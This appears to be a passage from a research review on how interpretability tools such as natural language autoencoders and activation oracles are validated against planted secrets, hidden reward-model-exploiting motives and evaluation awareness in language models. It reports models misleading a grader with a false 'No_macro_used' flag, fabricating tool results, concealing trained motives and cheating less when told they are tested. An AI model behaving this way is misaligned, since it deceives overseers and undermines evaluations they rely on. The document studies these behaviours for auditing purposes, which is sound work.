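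The evidence suggests that the reward is at least part of the problem for the small released NLAs. Sood proposes adding a reward for reporting whether an influence changed the answer. If explanations then became as informative as the probes, that would be much stronger evidence that the original reward contributed to the problem.

### Training on the results of interventions

A more direct approach is to run the interventions first and train a model to report the results. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did this with two kinds of intervention on Qwen3-8B. One removed a hint such as "Hint: A" from an MMLU question. The other replaced part of the model's state while it read "Paris is the capital of" with the corresponding state from "Rome is the capital of". A separate explainer model, either a copy of Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B, had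 to predict whether the output would change and what the new output would be. The target model stayed fixed.

| Explainer | Both parts right, hint removed | Both parts right, state replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Training made a large difference, and the copy of the target model did better than the other model. Li, Guo and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, but the copy's advantage on the hints could have a simpler explanation. A copy of Qwen3-8B can predict what Qwen3-8B would answer without the hint by answering the question itself, while Llama has to learn where Qwen's answers differ from its own.

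The advantage also depends more on how similar the explainer is to the model it explains than on whether they are the same model. In a third task, the researchers trained explainers to describe sparse autoencoder features of Llama-3.1-8B, then tested them on whole activations, which were not in the training data. The score is 100 times the correlation between the activity predicted from a description and the real activity. Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7 on its own activations, and the older Llama-3-8B scored 49.3. Qwen3-8B scored 21.1, which was worse than copying the description of the most similar training feature (38.9). With 0.8 percent of the training data, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71 to 89 percent of its final scores, depending on the test.

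Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on the results of their prompt edits, and found no privileged access. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical data about Qwen, then trained both on identical data about Llama. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. They suggest that privileged access may be fragile, or that it needs more data to appear on their more varied task.

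The training generalised to hints, which were not in the training data. Before training, Qwen3-8B always claimed that a user's opinion about a moral dispute had changed its answer. Afterwards, it claimed this in 82 percent of the cases where the opinion had changed the answer and 9 percent of those where it hadn't. Opus 4.8, which saw only the transcripts, did so in 67 and 12 percent of these cases. On MMLU questions with hints, the trained model's false alarm rate was still 53 percent, compared with 10 percent for Opus.

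Training a model to explain itself can also change its behaviour, which would make the explanations it was trained on out of date. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found that the model's explanations can match its changed behaviour instead. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour, with a penalty that kept its behaviour close to the original, but some of its answers still changed. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79 percent of the time for exam hints, 82 percent for moral disputes and 63 percent for refusals. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the original behaviour better.

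Guo and colleagues then copied activations between prompts where the hint had different effects. Changes that shifted the model's answer also shifted its explanation, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty. The explanation therefore seems to draw on much of the same computation as the answer. The result also fits the simpler route, in which the model explains its answer by working it out again, because that would reuse the same computation.

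All these explainers need someone to ask a specific question, such as whether removing a particular hint would change the answer. An auditor who doesn't suspect the hint needs an open-ended explanation, and Karvonen and colleagues had less success training models to write those. The explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits but made stronger models' predictions worse, because the explanations made confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

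## Testing descriptions of states that nobody can observe

During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and wrote `No_macro_used=True` at the top of its script. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLA's explanations described this line as a way to mislead a grader, although the model's output never mentioned a grader. The line looks suspicious, but the transcript can't confirm that the model was thinking about a grader.

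Researchers have found three ways to test a description of a state that nobody can observe. They can plant a secret in a model and see whether explanations reveal it, change the model's circumstances in ways that should change the state, or look for other evidence that should exist if the explanation is right.

### Planted secrets

The simplest planted secrets are the hidden words described earlier. Anthropic reports that activation oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four audits of models with planted knowledge or behaviour. They did worse only on the fourth, where ordinary prompting could already get the model to reveal its secret. In one of the four audits, the oracle had to notice that extra training had made a model broadly misaligned, and the researchers gave it the difference between the retrained and original models' activations on the same prompt.

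These results are good evidence that the oracles were reading the activations, because the oracles were trained only on the original models and couldn't have learned the secrets in training. An oracle might still infer something that the target model hasn't. In Anthropic's example, a model represents several details about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish, and an oracle trained to predict demographics infers it. This is less of a worry when the oracle reads a secret word at the start of the model's turn, before the model has produced any clues.

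Whether an explanation reveals the word can depend on the layer. Bazzani and Mossing had a judge read each NLA explanation and guess three words. For the models hiding "snow", "ship", "moon", "jump", "smile" and "flag", their standard NLA revealed the word more often from an earlier layer's activation than from layer 24's, even though they had trained it only on layer 24. Their NLA that reads 28 layers at once did better on these models. An auditor who used the standard NLA only at layer 24 could have missed words that it revealed at earlier layers.

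### A hidden motive

A motive is harder to find than a word, because an auditor has to connect it to the model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford paper that listed 52 preferences shared by all reward models, such as favouring recipes with chocolate and penalising advice to see a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal why. An auditor who gets an omelette recipe with chocolate in it still has to discover that the model added the chocolate because it had learned that reward models favour it.

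Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave this audit to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent could always talk to the model, and in some runs it could also use an NLA or a sparse autoencoder, or search the training data. Claude Opus 4.6 then judged whether the agent's report identified the root cause.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA |
|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the root cause, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed |
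| All of it | Agents found the root cause more often |
| Only the first stage, including the invented documents | No benefit, because searching already worked well |

Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any of these conditions. They revealed features for individual preferences, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. The NLA helped agents connect a preference to its cause, but it didn't help them find significantly more preferences.

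The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through, the usual choice for Claude models, often mentioned particular preferences but never mentioned reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't have earlier work to tell them which layer to read.

The NLA had another advantage because both of its parts began as copies of the model under audit. Their weights already carried some knowledge of the Oxford paper, even though the NLA's training texts didn't include the invented documents. The verbalizer could therefore have detected chocolate in an activation and supplied "known reward model biases" from its own weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the result as drawing out the model's latent knowledge. That helps an auditor wherever the knowledge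 was stored, but it doesn't show that the model was representing reward models while it wrote the recipe. One control would be to give the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 writing a recipe with chocolate. If the explanations still mentioned reward-model bias, the idea would have come from the verbalizer.

The grading also favoured tools that read the model's internals. The researchers changed an earlier rubric so that a report could succeed by showing that the model internally labels its own behaviour as reward-model bias, which an agent could do by quoting the NLA. This is reasonable when everyone knows the label is correct, but in an audit of a production model there would be nothing to confirm the same quotation.

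### From planted to natural content

As the previous section described, planted secrets stand out in a conversation, and NLAs and oracles stopped helping when Karvonen and colleagues moved on to ordinary behaviour. A secret word also stays the same in every conversation, whereas a model may suspect it is being tested in one conversation and not in the next. A reader that can name a constant secret may still be unable to track a state that changes between conversations.

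Natural content could in some ways be easier to read than planted secrets. A model may have learned it from far more text and use it in many more situations, which might give it a clearer representation. Researchers can't settle this with planted secrets because they have too few natural cases with known answers for comparison. Šekrst and Geld point out that for hidden objectives and strategic deception, the only available ground truth is what researchers plant, and a production model won't have it.

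I would therefore treat finding a planted secret as a minimum standard. If a reader can't find a motive that researchers trained into a model, it is unlikely to be reliable on subtler ones. Success shows that the reader can report content of that kind, from that layer, in that model.

### Suspicion of a test

Researchers have studied one natural state in detail, *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters because a model may behave better in a recognised test than it would with real users. Transcripts can understate this awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites measurements by the UK AI Security Institute, which asked two Claude models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation. Opus 4.6 identified evaluations more often than Opus 4.5 (45.5 versus 12.5 percent of the time), but it mentioned a test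 without being asked less often (2.3 versus 11.0 percent).

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to study how often a model had noticed that it was being tested, because asking it afterwards lets it combine clues it hadn't combined before, and a deceptive model might lie. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer named Kyle would shut it down and was having an affair. The model didn't blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but an NLA explanation included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

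To measure this across many transcripts, the researchers explained the activations at 50 random tokens in each response. A language model judged whether each explanation referred to an evaluation, and a transcript counted as showing evaluation awareness if at least one explanation did. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the judge on 97 percent of them.

They then made three comparisons that should change how strongly the model suspects a test:

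- **Evaluations and real use.** They compared 16 evaluations with transcripts of real use. Two of 50 internal coding transcripts (4 percent) counted as aware, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5 percent on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. Stated awareness was above 5 percent only on the blackmail test.
- **Steering.** They subtracted activations for a matched control prompt from activations for a prompt stating that the model was undergoing testing. Adding the resulting vectors raised the measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting them lowered it.
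- **More realistic prompts.** Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness was the same or lower on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

The direction is right each time, but the percentages don't show how strongly the model suspects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that the measure is not calibrated and that counting a transcript as aware because of any one of 50 tokens is arbitrary. If each explanation mentions a test with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ explanations does so is

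$$1-(1-p)^n$$

*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog article about the method, reports a rate of 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and under 1 percent in real user conversations. With 50 tokens, 26 percent corresponds to a $p$ of about 0.6 percent. The same $p$ would give about 6 percent with 10 tokens and 70 percent with 200. Explanations of the same response aren't independent, so the real rate would probably change less, but it would still depend on how many tokens the researchers chose to read.

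The measure also misses awareness that the model states openly. On the blackmail test, it found fewer aware transcripts than a text search did, partly because the model mentioned the test in only a small part of a long response. But even explanations of tokens next to such a mention didn't refer to a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

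### Belief or formatting

Šekrst and Geld accept that some state tracks the difference between evaluations and real use, but they object that none of the three comparisons shows that this state is a belief about a test. A state that represented an artificial prompt or the formatting of a benchmark would change in the same way.

This objection is strongest for the comparison with real use. The phrases that counted as awareness included "Consistent with swebench task format" and "Hausa/Yoruba MMLU-style question conventions". A model could recognise either format without believing that anyone was testing it, since students also paste exam questions into chatbots. The comparison did include real conversations flagged for harmful content or attempts to get around the model's safety training. Awareness was low there too, so a harmful topic is probably not enough to produce it. But those conversations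 aren't formatted like a benchmark.

More realistic prompts have the same problem. The rewritten chemistry question is formatted less like a test and is also more believable as a real request, so either change could explain the result.

Steering is different because the vectors came from a statement about testing rather than a change of format. The researchers added them at every layer, including the one that the NLA reads, so the verbalizer received an activation that already contained information about testing. It is therefore not surprising that the explanations mentioned a test. Subtracting the vectors is more informative because it reduced mentions that had arisen naturally. Those mentions must depend partly on something that resembles the effect of a statement about testing. This is some evidence against a pure formatting account, although the mentions could depend on the topic of testing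 rather than a belief.

To tell whether explanations that mention an evaluation reflect the model's belief that it is being tested or only the prompt's formatting, researchers would have to vary the two independently. A student might ask for help with a multiple-choice question from last year's exam, which is formatted like a test but isn't a test of the model. An evaluator might send a casual request about a folder whose files all date from the same second, which looks staged but isn't formatted like a benchmark. If explanations mentioned an evaluation in the first case but not the second, formatting would account for them better than belief.

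### A model that marks its suspicion

A model organism published in November 2026 comes close to such a test. Model organisms are models trained to have a property so that researchers can study it. The developers wanted this one to show, without putting it into words, when it recognised an evaluation. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models called X100, which add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most of the model's reasoning about evaluations and the symbol, but kept the symbol in its answers.

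The researchers then told the model that it was an X100 and, in some conditions, added a statement about its situation. These are the percentages of answers that contained the symbol:

| Source of the prompts | No statement | "Evaluation" | "Deployment" | "Not an evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU exam questions | 99.7 | 99.9 | 98.3 | 0.1 |
| HarmBench harmful requests | 5.0 | 94.3 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
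| WildChat user conversations | 14.8 | 62.1 | 7.6 | 0.2 |

Without a statement, the symbol mostly follows the prompt's format. It appears on nearly every exam question and rarely on harmful requests, even though both come from benchmarks. Across about 3,200 prompts, it tended to appear where the original Qwen model had remarked that a prompt looked like a test question (a rank correlation of 0.42). It had a slight negative correlation (−0.09) with remarks that someone might be testing the model's intentions. This fits what Šekrst and Geld suspect about benchmark formatting.

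But format can't explain the last column, because the exam questions kept their format and one statement still reduced the symbol from 99.7 to 0.1 percent. So this model can recognise the format of a test without classifying the situation as an evaluation. The word "deployment" had little effect on exam questions, perhaps because a deployed model can still receive a test.

The result doesn't show which of the two the NLA was describing in Opus 4.6, a different model. The organism also learned when to use the symbol partly from benchmark answers that included it and user conversations that didn't, so its training encouraged it to rely on format. And it may have dropped the symbol because the system prompt made the rule inapplicable, without forming any belief about its situation.

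The organism is more useful for testing readers. Its developers tried ten probes, 22 ways of scoring the J-lens, and activation oracles, all built on the original Qwen model so that they would have no information about what the symbol meant. They used each one to predict from activations whether the symbol would appear. Just before the model began to reason, the median AUROC over four benchmarks was 0.661 for the best probe, 0.717 for the best J-lens score and 0.632 for the best oracle question, where guessing gives 0.5. These figures probably overstate performance somewhat, because they are the best of many attempts. On one of the four benchmarks, all three were near chance.

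In another benchmark, every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. A reader that detected only this difference in format would have seemed excellent at detecting evaluation awareness.

The developers didn't test NLAs, but researchers could use the same model to test whether NLA explanations follow format. They could generate explanations of its activations on the exam questions with and without the statement "not an evaluation". If the symbol disappeared but the explanations still described an evaluation, the explanations would be following the format. Searching them for the word "evaluation" wouldn't be enough, because the statement contains that word.

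### Evidence in the training data

An explanation can also lead researchers to look for something they otherwise would not have. This happened with early versions of Opus 4.6 that replied to English prompts in other languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied five transcripts in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and counted how often the NLA explanations mentioned each language. Mentions of the reply's language appeared persistently and well before the reply began, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

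The explanations described a user who was writing in English but had a different first language. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They later found such examples.

This is good evidence because the prediction was specific and the search could have failed. It supports the explanations' account of which language the model was representing and explains the fixation on small cues, but it is less clear that the model believed anything about the user. Training on such examples could instead teach a model to recognise English that reads like a translation and to reply in the original language. To distinguish these possibilities, an English speaker could ask about a letter and explain that a friend had translated it from Russian. This should weaken any belief that the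 user is Russian without weakening the model's recognition of translated text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to investigate "answer thrashing", in which Opus 4.6 repeatedly wrote a wrong answer, such as 48, although its calculations kept giving 24. They already suspected that the model had memorised maths problems with wrong answers. Explanations that match a hypothesis are less convincing when researchers held it beforehand, because each explanation contains many claims and people may notice the ones that fit.

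### Fabricated records and silent mathematics

In the broken-tool test mentioned earlier, Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to look up a fact, find a citation or check a status. They kept the cases where the response gave an invented result without disclosing that it was invented, then generated explanations of activations from the invented passage. A judge checked these explanations for signs that the model represented the result as untrue, such as the phrase "mock license records".

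The transcript shows that the record is invented, but not that the model represented it as invented. "Mock" might describe text that looks like sample data, which is common in programming tutorials. A useful control would repeat the task with a working tool that returned similar records. If explanations of these genuine records also contained "mock", the word would not be a sign of dishonesty. The results also varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use this test to compare types of NLA.

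They used it to study how widely the signal was spread. Explaining the average of several neighbouring activations takes less compute than explaining each one. As the window of averaged activations grew, explanations revealed the fabrication more often, until the window became longer than the invented passage. Secret words show up mostly at the start of the model's turn, and averaging only made explanations reveal them less often. A null result from averaged activations is therefore weak evidence that a brief state was absent.

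In their mathematics test, also described earlier, an explanation passes if it mentions a plausible technique for a problem that the model answered without written working. But several techniques may be plausible for the same problem. Suppose the question asks for the sum of the roots of $x^2-7x+12=0$. Vieta's formula gives 7 directly from the coefficient of $x$. Factoring gives the roots 3 and 4, which also add to 7. An explanation that mentions Vieta's formula would pass even if the model had factored the equation or remembered the answer.

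A verbalizer could recover only the problem from the activation and then suggest a suitable technique itself. A better test would be to find intermediate values that only one method produces, here 3 and 4, and change them. If replacing 4 with 5 made the model answer 8, the model was probably adding the roots.

### When two methods agree

When no single test is decisive, researchers often rely on agreement between methods. How much this adds depends on whether the methods make the same mistakes. Let $S$ mean that the model has the state in question. After two readers both report it, the odds that they are right are

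$$\frac{P(S\mid \text{both})}{P(\text{not }S\mid \text{both})}=\frac{P(S)}{P(\text{not }S)}\times\frac{P(\text{both}\mid S)}{P(\text{both}\mid \text{not }S)}$$

Suppose that 20 percent of models have the state, and that each reader reports it in 80 percent of models that have it and 20 percent of those that don't. One report raises the probability that a model has the state from 20 to 50 percent. If the readers' errors are independent, a second report raises it to 80 percent. If instead the second reader repeats 60 percent of the first reader's false alarms, the second report raises it only to 57 percent, so it adds little.

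Different activation readers can make the same errors for several reasons. An NLA and an oracle that both began as copies of the target model may make the same guess about a user from their name. Two NLAs trained on the same summaries may learn the same false assumptions, and *How robust are natural language autoencoders* found that later training can leave most of them in place. A probe fitted to benchmarks and user conversations may respond to formatting, as an NLA might. Using a judge from the same model family adds another source of shared error. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an online review, raises this concern about Anthropic's evaluations, where the evaluators come largely from one family and may agree because they share assumptions.

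Agreement may also support only part of a claim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generally found strong agreement between NLA explanations and sparse autoencoder features, but the explanations were often more specific than the features. A feature for testing would support the claim that the model represents a test, but not that it believes it is being tested. The faulty training examples were stronger corroboration because they didn't come from reading activations.

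### Recent system cards

Developers now report internal signs of evaluation awareness in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. In its card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic covers both measuring unverbalized awareness and inhibiting the model's internal representations of it. In the June 2026 card for Mythos 5, Anthropic describes awareness of evaluation and reasoning about grading as significant and "not always verbalized", and introduces more detailed measurements.

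The card for Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, also makes a claim about the effects of evaluation awareness. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the tools' readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

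These scores are only as reliable as the readings behind them, and the tests in the previous section showed that readings seldom reveal what caused an answer. The main objection from cheema is that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether the audit made the model look safer than it is.

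In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured behaviour directly in a small experiment, using a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 percent of runs, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. The rest of the task stayed the same, so its formatting can't explain the drop. Peralice calls the work tentative, and a model told it is being tested may not behave like one that only suspects it.

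Researchers could combine this experiment with an NLA by looking only at runs without the added line. These runs all start from the same prompt, so its formatting can't explain differences between them. If the model cheated less often in runs where earlier explanations had mentioned a test, that would be better evidence of a real suspicion than another reader's agreement. The evidence would be stronger still if steering against the suspicion made the cheating return.
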